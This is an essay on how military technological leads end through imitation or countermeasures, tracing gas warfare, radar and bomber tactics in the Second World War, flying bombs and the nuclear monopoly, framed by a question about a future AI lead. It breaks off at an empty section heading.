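# Countermeasures and Imitation: Two Ways a Military Advantage Ends, and Which an AI Lead Would Follow

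## Two ways to close a military gap: copying and countering

A military advantage is a gap between what one side's forces can do to an opponent and what the opponent can do in return. Some gaps come from numbers or geography. Others come from a capability, such as a weapon, a sensor or a way of organising forces, that one side (the leader) has and the other (the rival) lacks. States have tried to open and close gaps of the second kind throughout the industrial age, and they are now doing so in artificial intelligence, where the United States and China each hope to get ahead. How long an AI lead would last, and how much it would be worth, depends a good deal on how it would end. In military history, rivals have mainly closed such gaps in two ways, by copying the capability or by countering it.

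One way to close a military gap is imitation, or copying, in which the rival acquires the same capability. Inventing it independently, buying it, stealing the plans and taking apart a captured example all count as copying, so long as both sides end up with it. After Britain built the *Dreadnought*, a battleship armed with big guns, Imperial Germany built a comparable ship and so challenged British superiority at sea. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) contrasts this case with modern jet fighters.

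In the other pattern, the rival finds a countermeasure, or counter, which is a device, tactic or organisation that makes the leader's capability work less well. The rival doesn't need to have the capability it counters. For example, an army without poison gas can still protect its soldiers with gas masks.

Leaders then respond with counter-countermeasures, changes that restore the capability after a counter has appeared. When German submarines carried receivers that picked up the radar of Allied aircraft, for example, the Allies moved to a shorter wavelength that the receivers could not detect. The term comes from electronic warfare. *FM 24-33*, a US Army communications manual, gives a narrower version of the idea, in which the aim is to keep "friendly effective use of the electromagnetic spectrum" while an enemy tries to prevent it.

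### The same gap, closed twice

Suppose the leader's weapon succeeds 90% of the time and the rival's succeeds 30% of the time. The rival can close this 60-point gap by copying the leader's weapon, which raises its own success rate to 90%, or by countering it, which lowers the leader's to 30%.

| | Leader's success rate | Rival's success rate | Gap | Hits if each side fires 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
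| At the start | 90% | 30% | 60 points | 120 |
| Rival copies | 90% | 90% | 0 | 180 |
| Rival counters | 30% | 30% | 0 | 60 |

In the last two rows, copying increases the total damage by half and countering cuts it by half. Looking only at the gap would miss this difference.

Copying lets the rival do more damage but doesn't make it any safer. The leader still hits it 90 times in 100, but now takes 90 hits instead of 30. Countering cuts the rival's own losses by two thirds and leaves the leader as exposed as before. So a state that wants to threaten others has reason to copy, while a state that mainly wants to be left alone may need only a counter.

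Copying and countering also differ in how much they reward shooting first. Suppose each side has one shot, and a hit stops the target from replying. If both succeed 90% of the time, as after copying, the side that fires first survives 91% of the time and the side that waits survives 10% of the time. If both succeed 30% of the time, as after countering, the figures are 79% and 70%. The benefit of going first is the square of the shared success rate, which is 81 percentage points in the first case and 9 in the second. Real forces have more than one shot, and some of them survive a hit, which changes these figures a great deal. Still, two equally deadly sides can both be very nervous about being hit first, and the size of the gap between them doesn't show this.

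The example also assumes that everything else is equal, which it often isn't. During the Cold War the Soviet Union had more troops and tanks than the United States, but according to CNAS (2019), a Washington defence think tank, American technology largely made up for the difference. Strategists call this an offset, a deliberate attempt to make up for a rival's strength with a different strength. A Soviet counter to the technology would have left the Soviets ahead because of their numbers, rather than tied at 30%.

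### What each one takes

To copy a weapon, a rival has to build, crew, maintain and replace it, which generally takes an industry something like the leader's. Scholars who study when states copy and when they counter disagree about how similar that industry must be. Gilli and Gilli hold that weapons have grown so complex that imitation no longer saves time or money, and when they wrote, China was struggling to bring its fighters up to the American standard. Steed (2013), in *There Ain't No Copyright in Strategy*, worried more about free riders, since a state that waits for someone else's innovation to work avoids the cost of the research. But he too conceded that the organisation, money and expertise needed to sustain a copy can be daunting.

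Some weapons are harder to copy than others. Copying a stealth fighter requires an aerospace industry, while copying a cheap drone requires very little. Strong states also sometimes copy weaker ones. Özkan (2026) points out that major powers, looking for alternatives to increasingly expensive fighter jets and missiles, now emulate weaker states' use of one-way attack drones, which fly into their targets.

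A counter may need only knowledge of one weakness. Steed's examples are the militias in Somalia in 1993, whose tactics restricted the use of American firepower and exploited a perceived American fear of casualties, and the fighters in Iraq and Afghanistan who used cheap tactical innovations against a high-tech army. None of these groups could have built an American aircraft, but they didn't need to. Unlike a copied weapon, which is useful against anyone, a counter is useful only against the thing it counters, and if the leader removes the weakness, the rival is behind again.

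A counter can also end the leader's advantage over third parties. Suppose the example includes a bystander whose weapons also succeed 30% of the time. If the rival copies the leader, or counters it and keeps the method to itself, the leader loses its advantage over the rival but stays 60 points ahead of the bystander. If the counter spreads, the leader's success rate drops to 30% against everyone, so it loses its lead over the bystander too. Counters that consist mostly of knowledge should spread easily, since telling an ally about a weakness takes fewer resources than giving it a factory.

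Steed would object that copies spread as well. He argues that strategists usually picture two adversaries and forget the onlookers, some of whom plan to replicate what they see. He considers this the greater danger because everyone already expects an enemy to adapt. The objection is fair, since a leader whose advantage has been copied by one rival stays ahead of third parties only until they can copy it too. How long that takes depends on how hard the technology is to build.

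### Counters are often partial, and leaders often recover

In the example, the counter takes the leader all the way down to 30%, but few counters are that effective. *Employment of Search Radar in Relations to Enemy Countermeasures*, a US Navy account of the submarine war, gives figures for a counter that could be expected to work well, the German receiver that warned a submarine of approaching radar. At night in the Bay of Biscay, over the four months to January 1944, the receiver reduced the number of submarines that aircraft sighted by at most 69%. Averaged over day and night and over other waters, the reduction was possibly 25 to 50%.

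In the example, a 69% cut takes the leader from 90% to 28%, which wipes out the lead. A cut of 25 to 50% leaves it between 45% and 68%, much worse than before but still well ahead of the rival. The study's general lesson was that even a counter with excellent theoretical performance is rarely used widely and effectively enough to justify abandoning the weapon, and that prompt counter-countermeasures usually restore most of the weapon's lost effectiveness. This judgement comes from the winning side, which had engineers and aircraft to spare, so a poorer leader might not recover as well.

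Copying is harder to undo than countering. The leader can build a better weapon, but it can't easily make the rival forget how to build the one it copied, so any gap that reopens is usually in a new weapon.

### Kinds of counter

Counters come in a handful of kinds, and most real defences mix several.

Detecting means finding the attacker early enough to intercept or avoid it, as radar did with bombers. The submarines' receivers are another example, since a crew that knew an aircraft was coming could dive.

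Jamming uses noise to drown out the signal that a weapon or sensor depends on. Deception misleads the weapon or sensor, either by replacing a true signal with a false one, which is called spoofing, or by using a physical decoy. German submarines released metal-coated balloons to draw off radar searches, but these mostly failed because they were too small to show up.

Hardening and dispersing reduce the damage a weapon does once it arrives. Covering an aircraft hangar with concrete is hardening, and so is wearing a gas mask. Dispersing might mean spreading aircraft over twenty airfields instead of one, so that each bomb may hit as reliably as before but destroy only a twentieth as many.

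Outnumbering is unusual because it can defeat a weapon without reducing the weapon's own performance. Imagine a defender with 50 interceptor missiles, each of which succeeds 90% of the time, facing 100 cheap drones. The missiles stop 45 drones and 55 get through, so the defence stops fewer than half the drones even though each missile works as well as before. An article in War on the Rocks makes a similar argument about cost. It expects the United States to fail over time if it competes only with expensive systems against cheap and increasingly capable ones. The success rate per shot can therefore mislead, and a better measure is what the capability achieves against the whole force an enemy can send.

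Retaliation does not belong on this list because it leaves the leader's weapon 90% effective and only gives the leader a reason not to use it. If the threat stops being credible, the leader can immediately use the weapon at that full effectiveness, whereas a good counter makes the weapon itself less effective. Copying often provides the means to retaliate, so the two tend to occur together.

Sabotage differs from copying and countering because it stops the lead from being built. In February 1943, Norwegian commandos blew up the heavy-water plant at Vemork to keep Germany from getting an atomic bomb, and there was no German bomb yet to copy or counter. Saboteurs have to act early, so they need to know early that there is something worth wrecking.

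### One advantage, both fates

Rivals often try both copying and countering. Mahnken (2011), in *Weapons*, wrote that after the United States had held a battlefield edge in precision-guided weapons for some twenty years, other countries and non-state groups were acquiring such weapons and also developing countermeasures against them. According to Liou, Musgrave and Daniel in *The Imitation Game*, China's navy spent decades countering American sea power with different capabilities instead of trying to match it, then began building its own aircraft carriers. They do not read the carrier building as a sign of strength.

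If both sides copy a weapon and both sides counter it, they may finish near 30% each, after paying for both the weapon and the defence. The order also matters, because a rival that copies the weapon before countering it spends some years both dangerous and exposed, while countering first makes it safe before it becomes dangerous.

Four questions, then, sort out any particular case:

- What did the rival copy, and was the copy as good as the original?
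- What did it counter, and how much of the capability did the counter take away?
- How long did each take?
- Did the leader recover?

The time in the third question is the lag between the leader's first use of a capability and the rival's copy of it or counter to it. Lags vary widely. Modest tactical innovations tend to work only briefly because opponents soon find an answer, according to Military Strategy Magazine. *Beyond Fast Followership*, from the Singapore institute RSIS, reports that the cycle of modification in the war in Ukraine has shortened to days or weeks. A copy of a weapon and a counter to it can also have quite different lags, and poison gas is one of the clearest examples.

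German troops made the first large chlorine attack at Ypres, in Belgium, on 22 April 1915. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the effect was local because the Germans were not ready to exploit the opening before their victims developed countermeasures. The first countermeasure took about a week. Scientific American reported that June that over a million respirators had gone out to British troops toward the end of April. Volunteers had made these simple covers for the mouth and nose from stockinette and cotton wool. They worked poorly and failed against gas that reached the trenches in a dense cloud, and the physiologist J. S. Haldane went back to Flanders to test larger, helmet-shaped coverings with chemically soaked cotton. By 1917 soldiers had a hood with a mica window, and *Poison Gases in Trench Warfare* (1917), a medical note, rated the mask the most successful method of dealing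 with gas attacks.

The British took five months to copy the weapon. At Loos, in late September 1915, British engineers released chlorine of their own, and the wind shifted and blew some of it back toward them.

Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide and sulfur mustard followed chlorine, and mustard burns skin that a mask leaves bare. But *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* records that France, Britain, Russia, Austria-Hungary, Italy and the United States all used chemical weapons before the war ended, so any advantage the newer gases regained over masks was not Germany's alone.

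## 1932 to 1945: radar against bombers, and the answers to radar

After the First World War, the weapon European governments feared most was the long-range bomber, which could fly over an army and drop explosives or gas on the cities behind it. In *A Fear for the Future* (1932), Stanley Baldwin told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". His claim carried weight because he had twice been prime minister and had spent most of the previous ten years on the committee that planned Britain's defence.

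The bomber's advantage lasted about eight years by day and somewhat longer by night. Radar, which uses radio echoes to find distant objects, then gave defenders a way to counter bombers. Until 1944, Britain and Germany took turns disrupting each other's radar and making their own work again.

### Why Baldwin was right in 1932

Baldwin argued that the sky was too big for fighters to defend. He assumed that bombers would come in at 20,000 feet or higher, and that the defenders of a large town would have to divide the air around it into sectors of ten to hundreds of cubic miles. A sector five miles square and 20,000 feet deep holds about 95 cubic miles. If it contained cloud or fog, he said, no expert in Europe believed that fighters could catch the odd aircraft flying through. The only defence he saw was to kill the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed yours.

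British defences also had little time to respond. They listened for engines, and in 1928 a government sub-committee thought sound was the only detection method with any hope of success, according to the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963). Concrete mirrors that focused the noise often picked up an aircraft only when it was five miles away. A bomber flying at 200 miles an hour covers five miles in 90 seconds, while a fighter of the period needed about ten minutes to climb to 20,000 feet. To meet the bomber at the coast, the fighter pilot had to take off while it was still more than 30 miles out, too far away to be heard.

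Fighters could wait in the air instead, but they soon ran low on fuel, and keeping one on patrol tied up several more that were climbing, refuelling or under repair. The newest bombers were also about as fast as the fighters chasing them. Baldwin's conclusion was sound given what was known in 1932, though "always" was a bold word for a technology less than thirty years old.

### From Daventry to the filter room

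According to the RAF Museum's *RADAR*, the Air Ministry first turned to the radio engineer Robert Watson-Watt because of rumours that Germany had a death ray. His assistant Arnold Wilkins worked out that a harmful ray would need far more power than any transmitter could supply. But Wilkins also recalled a Post Office report that passing aircraft disturbed radio reception, which suggested that radio might be used to detect bombers.

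In a test on 26 February 1935, a Heyford bomber flew near the BBC's short-wave transmitter at Daventry, and an experimental receiver picked up the disturbance it caused at a range of about eight miles. Air Marshal Sir Frederick Sowrey joked in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003) that a man up the mast with field glasses could have done as well.

In May a small team moved to a disused airfield at Orfordness, on the Suffolk coast, with four 75-foot wooden masts and a first-year budget of £12,300. They sent out short bursts of radio waves and timed the echoes. Radio waves travel about 186,000 miles a second, so an echo from an aircraft 39 miles away returns in roughly four ten-thousandths of a second. By the end of July, according to the Air Ministry, the team had tracked known aircraft out to 39 miles and located unknown ones at 33. That range gave just about enough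 warning for a fighter to climb and intercept.

In March 1936, when Baldwin was prime minister again, an MP asked him whether better defences had proved his claim wrong. Hansard's *Air Defence* records his reply that there had been valuable progress, and that it would not be in the public interest to say how.

After radar found a bomber, somebody still had to steer a fighter to it. In 1936 Henry Tizard, the scientist who chaired the Air Ministry's committee on air defence, had a small team at Biggin Hill airfield work out how. They assumed that radar would give about 15 minutes' warning, though it could not yet do so reliably, and practised on aircraft whose courses the controllers knew.

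At first the controllers calculated each meeting point with trigonometry and mechanical calculators, which was slow. As a shortcut, Tizard suggested treating the line from the fighters to the bombers as the base of an isosceles triangle. If the bombers were flying at 50 degrees to that line, for example, the controllers would send the fighters in at 50 degrees from the other end. Fighters flying at the same speed as the bombers would reach the top of the triangle when the bombers did, and faster fighters would get there a little early.

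By the end of 1936 the fighters were intercepting their targets more than 90% of the time, as long as the controller knew the bombers' height and the bombers stayed at it. When the bombers changed height, or the fighters arrived below them and had to climb, the rate fell to about 60%. The Air Ministry credited these trials, which lasted at least eighteen months, with producing the technique that won the Battle of Britain.

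Meanwhile the scientists were building a line of coastal radar stations called Chain Home. Five stations in south-east England were ready by 1938. They worked on wavelengths of 11 to 13 metres and sent radio energy over a wide area instead of sweeping a narrow beam. As a result, they could measure distance to within a mile or two, but an error in direction could put an aircraft 20 miles from its true position.

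The RAF dealt with this by combining ranges from neighbouring stations. If one station measures a raid at 60 miles and its neighbour measures it at 70, the raid must be near the point where a 60-mile circle around the first station crosses a 70-mile circle around the second. Staff in a filter room at Fighter Command's headquarters did this continuously on a large map. They threw out bad reports, merged the rest into a single track for each raid, and gave each track a number.

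Telephone operators then passed the tracks to group and sector operations rooms, which rebuilt the part of the map they needed. Sector controllers spoke to the pilots by radio. Because the radar stations faced out to sea, Observer Corps volunteers followed raids by eye once the aircraft had crossed the coast. People now call the whole arrangement the Dowding system, after Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding, who ran Fighter Command.

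The radar system needed constant attention. Height was the worst problem, because a station could measure it clearly only when the aircraft was between about 1.5 and 6 degrees above the horizon. Early on, one station put a German Dornier at 5,000 feet. A scientist in the filter room weighed the conflicting reports and settled on 18,000 feet, and the fighters found it there. Recruiting also went wrong at first, because the RAF's selection centre had decided that stockbrokers would make the best filter officers. Scientists attached to Fighter Command introduced tests of intelligence and character instead.

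### How much was radar, and how much was organisation?

Accounts of the Battle of Britain often report that before the war an interception rate of 30 to 50% counted as excellent, and that in 1940 the average was around 90%. The 90% figure seems to come from an official booklet of 1941, when the government had good reason to praise its fighters. It may not be based on a careful count, because the Air Ministry's later history records that Fighter Command's scientists routinely analysed night operations but never did the same for day operations.

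Other estimates don't agree with it or with each other. Lancaster University repeats an estimate that radar raised the chance of interception tenfold, and that operational research, the scientific study of how units use their equipment, doubled it again. If a twentyfold improvement ended at 90%, it started at 4.5%, far below the pre-war rates of 30 to 50%. Perhaps the tenfold figure compares radar with no warning at all, while the pre-war rates come from exercises in which defenders half expected the raid. Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities* argues that radar made the fighter force at least three times as strong in effect by removing the need for standing patrols, which is a different measure from the chance of interception.

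Comparing cases is more useful than multiplying these factors. In December 1941 the United States had a working radar on Oahu but lacked the organisation to use it. The operators detected the Japanese aircraft more than 100 miles from Pearl Harbor and reported them, but there was no functioning filter room to interpret the report. The officer who took the call told the operators not to worry, and the bombers got through.

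The Biggin Hill trials were close to the opposite case, organisation without much radar. With good procedures and an assumed warning, 90% of interceptions succeeded, but only 60% did when the controller had poor information about height. So about a third of the successful interceptions depended on accurate height, which was what Chain Home measured worst. Radar was indispensable because nothing else gave the warning, and Fighter Command's organisation determined how often the warning led to an interception.

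In the late summer of 1940, mass raids sometimes saturated the system. Scientists timed radar operators, tellers and plotters to find the weakest link, and among other changes they pressed Fighter Command to move filtering out of its single room and into the groups. Fighters also often failed to shoot down the aircraft they met. Even in 1942, only 15% of Fighter Command's combats destroyed the enemy aircraft. By 1944, after much better training in shooting, 50% did.

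Fighter Command also had some luck. German aircraft attacked radar stations at first, but according to the RAF Museum, Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, thought the attacks ineffective and turned to British cities. Britain developed radar a few years after bombers became a threat, but had it ready before the German attacks began. Daylight losses then led the Germans to bomb at night.

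The same system did badly at night. By day, a controller only had to bring a fighter within a few miles, because the pilot could then see the enemy. At night the pilot had to get within a few hundred yards, so errors of miles made the interception fail. Britain needed new ground radars that could follow one bomber and one fighter closely, and a small radar in the fighter.

Six of the new ground stations were working by the end of 1940. Each could handle only three or four engagements an hour, while German bombers were arriving at about fifteen an hour.

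Britain had more success against the radio beams that German bombers steered by. The first system, Knickebein, guided crews to the target along a beam about 0.3 degrees wide, in which they heard a steady tone. A second beam crossed the first where the crew should release their bombs. Any German bomber with an ordinary blind-landing receiver could use the system. An RAF aircraft picked up the signals in June 1940, before the large raids began. The Royal Air Force Historical Society lists British jammers against Knickebein (Aspirin) and the later X-Gerät (Bromide) and Y-Gerät (Domino and Benjamin). It also lists Meacon, an early case of spoofing, which imitated German radio beacons so that crews took false bearings.

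### Germany had radar too

Britain was one of several countries that developed radar before the war. A German scientist, Christian Hülsmeyer, patented "seeing with radio energy" in 1904, though little came of it for thirty years. In the 1930s the German naval scientist Rudolph Kühnold built a set to find warships, and in less than three years he could detect targets more than 50 miles away. The United States, the Soviet Union, France, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands also had projects. Most of them worked in secret from the same published physics, so several countries developed the counter to the bomber without copying it.

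On 18 December 1939, German radar detected 22 British Wellington bombers approaching the German coast in daylight, and fighters destroyed about half of them. Bomber Command then moved to night operations, much as the Germans did a year later.

Flying at night made the bombers safer but much less accurate. Kirby and Capey (1997), in *The air defence of Great Britain, 1920–1940*, consider why the RAF's scientists had concentrated on interception after 1935 and neglected its own bombers. The neglect showed in 1941, when statisticians studied photographs taken on that summer's night raids and concluded that only about a quarter of the crews who claimed to have attacked their target had done so. The Air Ministry thought even this estimate was too high.

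Germany meanwhile built a defence against night bombing. General Josef Kammhuber laid out a belt of control zones that eventually ran from Denmark through the Low Countries. The British called it the Kammhuber Line. Each zone had a long-range radar to give warning, a precise radar to track a bomber, and another to track a single German fighter, so that a controller could guide the fighter to the bomber by radio. British losses rose through 1941.

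The line was weak because each box could handle so few engagements at once. If a German box could manage four an hour, like the best of the early British stations, 600 bombers crossing twenty boxes over five hours would give the boxes time for 400 engagements, while the same 600 crossing two boxes in one hour would give them time for eight.

Bomber Command's new operational research section, formed in September 1941, reached the same conclusion by comparing losses on similar raids in similar weather. It recommended that at least 50 bombers an hour arrive at the target on dark nights and at least 80 when the moon was high. Commanders were nervous about packing aircraft so closely, but by the end of the war they were achieving ten times that density.

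The first full test of this "bomber stream" came on 30 May 1942, when 1,047 aircraft attacked Cologne in about 90 minutes. Bomber Command lost 41, or 3.9%. It lost about 3% over Essen two nights later and about 5% over Bremen in late June. The Air Ministry found that losses on all three raids were lower than expected from earlier raids on the same targets. The scientists had predicted at most one collision an hour over Cologne, and only one bomber was lost in a collision.

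The stream was a counter that needed better navigation and discipline but no new weapon. Its advantage did not last, because the Germans deepened the line and put radar into their night fighters. In the main attacks on the Ruhr between March and July 1943, Bomber Command lost about 4.7% of its sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft).

A bomber crew's first tour was 30 operations, so losses of 4 or 5% per operation were serious even though, in Baldwin's sense, 95% of the bombers were getting through. At 2% a crew had a 55% chance of finishing the tour, at 5% it had 21%, and at 10% only 4%. The defender only needed to destroy bombers faster than Britain could replace the aircraft and train the crews.

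### Window, and the fear of a copy

Britain had had a better countermeasure ready since the spring of 1942. It was strips of metal foil, code-named Window.

A strip of metal reflects radio waves most strongly when it is about half a wavelength long, because the waves then set up a strong current in it, which radiates back. Germany's main fighter-control and gun-laying radar, the Würzburg, used a wavelength of about 54 centimetres, so the strips that bombers dropped to jam it were about 27 centimetres long. A scattered bundle of around two thousand produced an echo like that of a heavy bomber. If every bomber in a stream dropped a bundle each minute, the screens filled with false aircraft and the controllers couldn't pick out the real ones.

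British commandos had helped to make the match exact by landing at Bruneval, on the French coast, in February 1942 and carrying off parts of a Würzburg. Militaries usually steal technology to copy it, but the British already had radar and wanted to learn how to defeat this one.

They then waited about fifteen months before using Window. It was so simple that a German officer who picked up a few strips in a field would understand it at once, and German bombers could be dropping their own within weeks. Trials had shown that British radar was vulnerable too. In 1942 the German air force still had enough bombers to exploit this, and Fighter Command had no radar that could pick out aircraft through the foil. The delay protected British cities but left British bomber crews exposed to German radar.

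German engineers had independently tested foil under the name Düppel, but Göring stopped the work for fear that the British would hear of it. Both sides therefore had the same counter to radar, and each withheld it because it expected the other to copy it.

When Britain finally used Window, in four raids on Hamburg, Bomber Command lost about 2.8% of its sorties. In the main Ruhr raids before that, it had lost about 870 aircraft in roughly 18,500 sorties. At the Hamburg rate it would have lost about 520, which is some 350 fewer bombers, each with a crew of seven. This estimate of the losses caused by the delay is probably too high, because the Germans would have started adapting sooner as well.

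By mid-1943 the British case for holding back foil had weakened, because most German bombers were committed in Russia and the Mediterranean and British night fighters were getting 10-centimetre radars, which coped better with foil. German aircraft dropped their own foil, Düppel, over England that October, about eleven weeks after Hamburg, and again in a bombing campaign in early 1944, when they still lost around 300 bombers. The result might well have been different if they had used it in 1942, so the British delay looks more defensible then than in mid-1943.

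### From Hamburg to Berlin

A force of 791 bombers attacked Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943, dropping clouds of foil to confuse German radar. Twelve were lost, or 1.5%. The loss rate rose to 2.2% on the second raid, 3.6% on the third and 4.1% on the fourth, on 2 August. A thunderstorm caused some of the losses on the last night, but German defences were already recovering.

They recovered partly by doing without the radars that Window had blinded. On 3 July, three weeks before Window was first used, at Hamburg, a former bomber pilot named Hajo Herrmann had tried a tactic the Germans called Wilde Sau, or Wild Boar. He sent single-engined day fighters over a burning city, where pilots could see bombers against the fires and searchlights. Other fighters roamed freely and joined the bomber stream on its way to the target, guided by a running radio commentary on where it was heading.

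When Bomber Command attacked Berlin on 23 August, one month after the first use of Window, it lost 56 of 727 aircraft, nearly 8%. The flight to Berlin was longer than the flight to Hamburg or the Ruhr and gave the fighters more time, so Window's failure wasn't the only cause of the losses. Still, the large gain of July had lasted only a few weeks.

A new German airborne radar, the SN-2, further reduced the effect of the foil strips. It worked on a wavelength of three to four metres, which only a strip nearly two metres long would reflect strongly, so the 27-centimetre strips barely showed. The first sets reached the squadrons in the autumn of 1943, and by early 1944 many night fighters had one. Modifications code-named Würzlaus and Nuremberg also made the Würzburg ground radars less vulnerable to foil.

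The bombers' own radar also gave them away. From January 1943 some of them carried H2S, a radar that drew a rough map of the ground beneath the aircraft. Within days a bomber carrying one crashed near Rotterdam, and German engineers took the set apart. They developed a counter, a receiver called Naxos that let night fighters home in on H2S transmissions, and it was in use about a year after the crash. They also made a copy, an airborne radar on the same short wavelength, but it reached only a few fighters in the spring of 1945, about two years after the crash.

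Britain used the same trick. In June 1943 RAF night fighters began carrying Serrate, which homed in on the radars of German night fighters.

Between November 1943 and March 1944, in the campaign that centred on Berlin, Bomber Command lost an average of 5.1% of the aircraft it sent on operations over Germany. The worst losses came near the end, with 78 of 823 aircraft lost over Leipzig in February, 72 of 811 over Berlin on 24 March, and 95 of 795, almost 12%, on the way to and from Nuremberg six nights later. On the March raid on Berlin, the wind was so strong that the crews measuring it for the whole force distrusted their readings, according to the Air Ministry, and the bomber stream scattered. The bombers relied on flying close together for protection, and they could do that only if they navigated accurately.

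Some people at Bomber Command now wanted to abandon the stream because fighters were hunting inside it. The scientists objected that spreading out would again expose the bombers to fighters directed by ground controllers in each box. They recommended sending several small, compact streams against several targets, with diversions to confuse the defence. They also advised against marking the route with flares, which probably helped the Germans more than the bombers. Headquarters did not want to change its methods until it was satisfied that they had failed, which took several bad nights. The scientists later thought they would have found the cause of the losses sooner if they had plotted German fighter movements on the same maps as the raids.

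On 13 July 1944 a German crew got lost and landed a Junkers 88 night fighter at Woodbridge in Suffolk. It carried an SN-2 radar and a receiver called Flensburg, which homed in on Monica, the radar that warned British bombers of attacks from behind. The RAF took Monica out of its bombers and soon began dropping longer strips of Window that worked against the SN-2.

| Move | First used | What it answered | Lag | Bomber Command losses |
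|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kammhuber Line | From 1940 | Night bombing | Months | Rising through 1941 |
| Bomber stream | May 1942 | One-fighter boxes | Under two years | 3.9% at Cologne, lower than expected |
| Window | July 1943 | Würzburg and airborne radar | Over a year after it was ready | 4.7% over the Ruhr before, 2.8% over Hamburg after |
| Wilde Sau | July 1943 | Saturated boxes, then Window | Already under trial | Nearly 8% at Berlin, 23 August |
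| SN-2 radar | Autumn 1943 | Window | About three months, longer for most units | 5.1% from November to March |
| Naxos | Winter 1943–44 | H2S | About a year | Included in the 5.1% |
| Split streams and longer Window | Spring and July 1944 | Freelance fighters and SN-2 | Several months | About 1% by late 1944 |

The last row makes the British counters look more effective than they were. In the spring of 1944 Bomber Command switched much of its effort to targets in France, which were closer and less well defended. After the Normandy landings the Germans lost the radar sites that had given them early warning, and Allied bombing cut their supply of aviation fuel. Jamming also became practicable on a large scale. It is hard to say how much each of these contributed to the fall to 1%. The winter losses, in turn, may make the counters look less effective than they were, because Berlin was a harder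 target.

American day bombers had gone through a shorter version of the same thing. On 17 August 1943 they lost 60 of the 376 they sent to Schweinfurt and Regensburg, and on 14 October they lost 77 of 291 at Schweinfurt. They stopped making deep raids without escort, and resumed deep raids in February 1944, when long-range fighters could go with them. The escorts fought the interceptors that the Germans sent up using radar, but did nothing to the radar itself.

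### 1944: the flying bomb and the rocket

In June 1944 Germany began firing V-1 flying bombs at London. The V-1 was a small pilotless jet aircraft with a warhead of nearly a ton. It flew low and at 350 to 400 miles an hour, faster than most fighters, so defenders had little time. But it flew straight and level and could not dodge, which made it an ideal target for a gun that could be aimed at its predicted position.

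Three recent Allied inventions together made such a gun possible. A new American radar, the SCR-584, followed the target automatically. An electronic calculator used the radar's measurements to aim the guns ahead of the target. The shells carried proximity fuzes, tiny radio sets that set off the explosive when they detected an aircraft nearby, so a shell could bring down an aircraft without hitting it.

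Results were poor at first, partly because the guns and fighters got in each other's way inland. In mid-July the commanders moved the guns to the coast, where they had a clear field of fire over the sea. In the first week there, the guns destroyed about 17% of the flying bombs that entered their belt. By 23 August they were destroying 60%, and in the last week of the month 74%. The number of shells needed to destroy one flying bomb fell from about 2,500 to about 100. On 28 August, 94 flying bombs approached the coast and only four got past the guns, fighters and balloons.

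The lag between the first V-1 and mastery of it was very short, about eleven weeks, but British intelligence had known since 1943 that a flying bomb was coming, and the new equipment already existed. The guns' success was brief because Allied troops overran most of the launch sites in France around the beginning of September. The V-1 was also easy to copy, and American engineers rebuilt it from wreckage and were test-flying their version by October.

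The V-2 rocket followed on 8 September. It climbed to the edge of space and came down about five minutes after launch at more than twice the speed of sound, so people near the impact heard it coming only after it had exploded. Radar could sometimes detect it rising, but no fighter could reach it and no gun could track it. Anti-Aircraft Command drew up a plan to fire a curtain of shells into the path predicted by radar, but the government never approved it because the chance of a hit was tiny and the falling shells would have been dangerous.

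Over a thousand V-2s reached Britain and killed about 2,700 people. Each carried about the same weight of explosive as a V-1, cost far more, and was too inaccurate to aim at anything smaller than a city. No defence could stop a V-2 in flight, but the missiles made little difference to the war. The Allies bombed the launching areas without much effect, because the crews fired from mobile platforms and drove away. The attacks ended on 27 March 1945, when advancing armies pushed the crews out of range.

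## From 1945: nuclear weapons, copied within four years and hard to defend against

Britain could endure a thousand V-2s because each carried only about a ton of explosive. The bomb the United States dropped from a single aircraft on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 had the force of about 15,000 tons. For a little over four years no other country had such a weapon.

### The monopoly

The United States tested its first nuclear device in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks later. Britain followed in October 1952, France in February 1960 and China in October 1964.

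American predictions of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb had varied widely. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw the wartime research, told the government that any country with good scientists could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought it might take twenty years. In July 1949, weeks before the Soviet test, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date.

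Espionage was one reason for the speed. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb followed it closely. Historians often estimate that this saved a year or two. But Soviet physicists had a lighter and more powerful design of their own, which they tested in 1951, so they would have built a bomb without the stolen design. Much of the work was industrial, such as mining enough uranium and building a reactor to turn some of it into plutonium. Soviet physicists also knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work.

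The Soviet Union copied the American bomb in four years but took about twenty-five to build a comparable nuclear force. Its first nuclear bomber, the Tu-4, was also a copy, based on American B-29s that had made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East, and it could reach most American cities only on a one-way flight. The Soviet Union first tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a bomb to the United States, in August 1957, twelve years after the first American bomb. It caught up with the United States in the number of ICBMs only around 1970.

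The United States also gained less from its monopoly than one might expect. It had about 13 bombs in 1947 and about 50 in mid-1948, when the monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin.

### Why stopping 90% was no longer enough

Losses of 5% a raid could wear down a bomber force in the Second World War because the bombers had to attack repeatedly. An attacker with nuclear weapons may need only one raid, so a defense that inflicts the same losses may not be enough.

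If an enemy launched 1,000 warheads and the defence stopped 90% of them, which would have been a superb result in 1944, 100 would still get through. A single warhead exploding over a major American city could kill a million people and reduce 100 square miles to rubble, according to *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by an American Physical Society panel of physicists and engineers. Even on the defenders' best day against the V-1, four flying bombs got through, and four nuclear warheads would have destroyed London.

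To have a 90% chance of stopping every warhead in an attack of 1,000, a defence would have to stop each one about 99.99% of the time. Against ten warheads, it would have to stop each one about 99% of the time. A defence that stops each warhead 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of stopping all ten.

Hardening and dispersal, which had protected aircraft on the ground, could still protect weapons, as concrete silos did for missiles. But cities could not be hardened in the same way, and hydrogen bombs, which the United States first tested in 1952, made shelters much less useful.

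### Bombers, missiles and decoys

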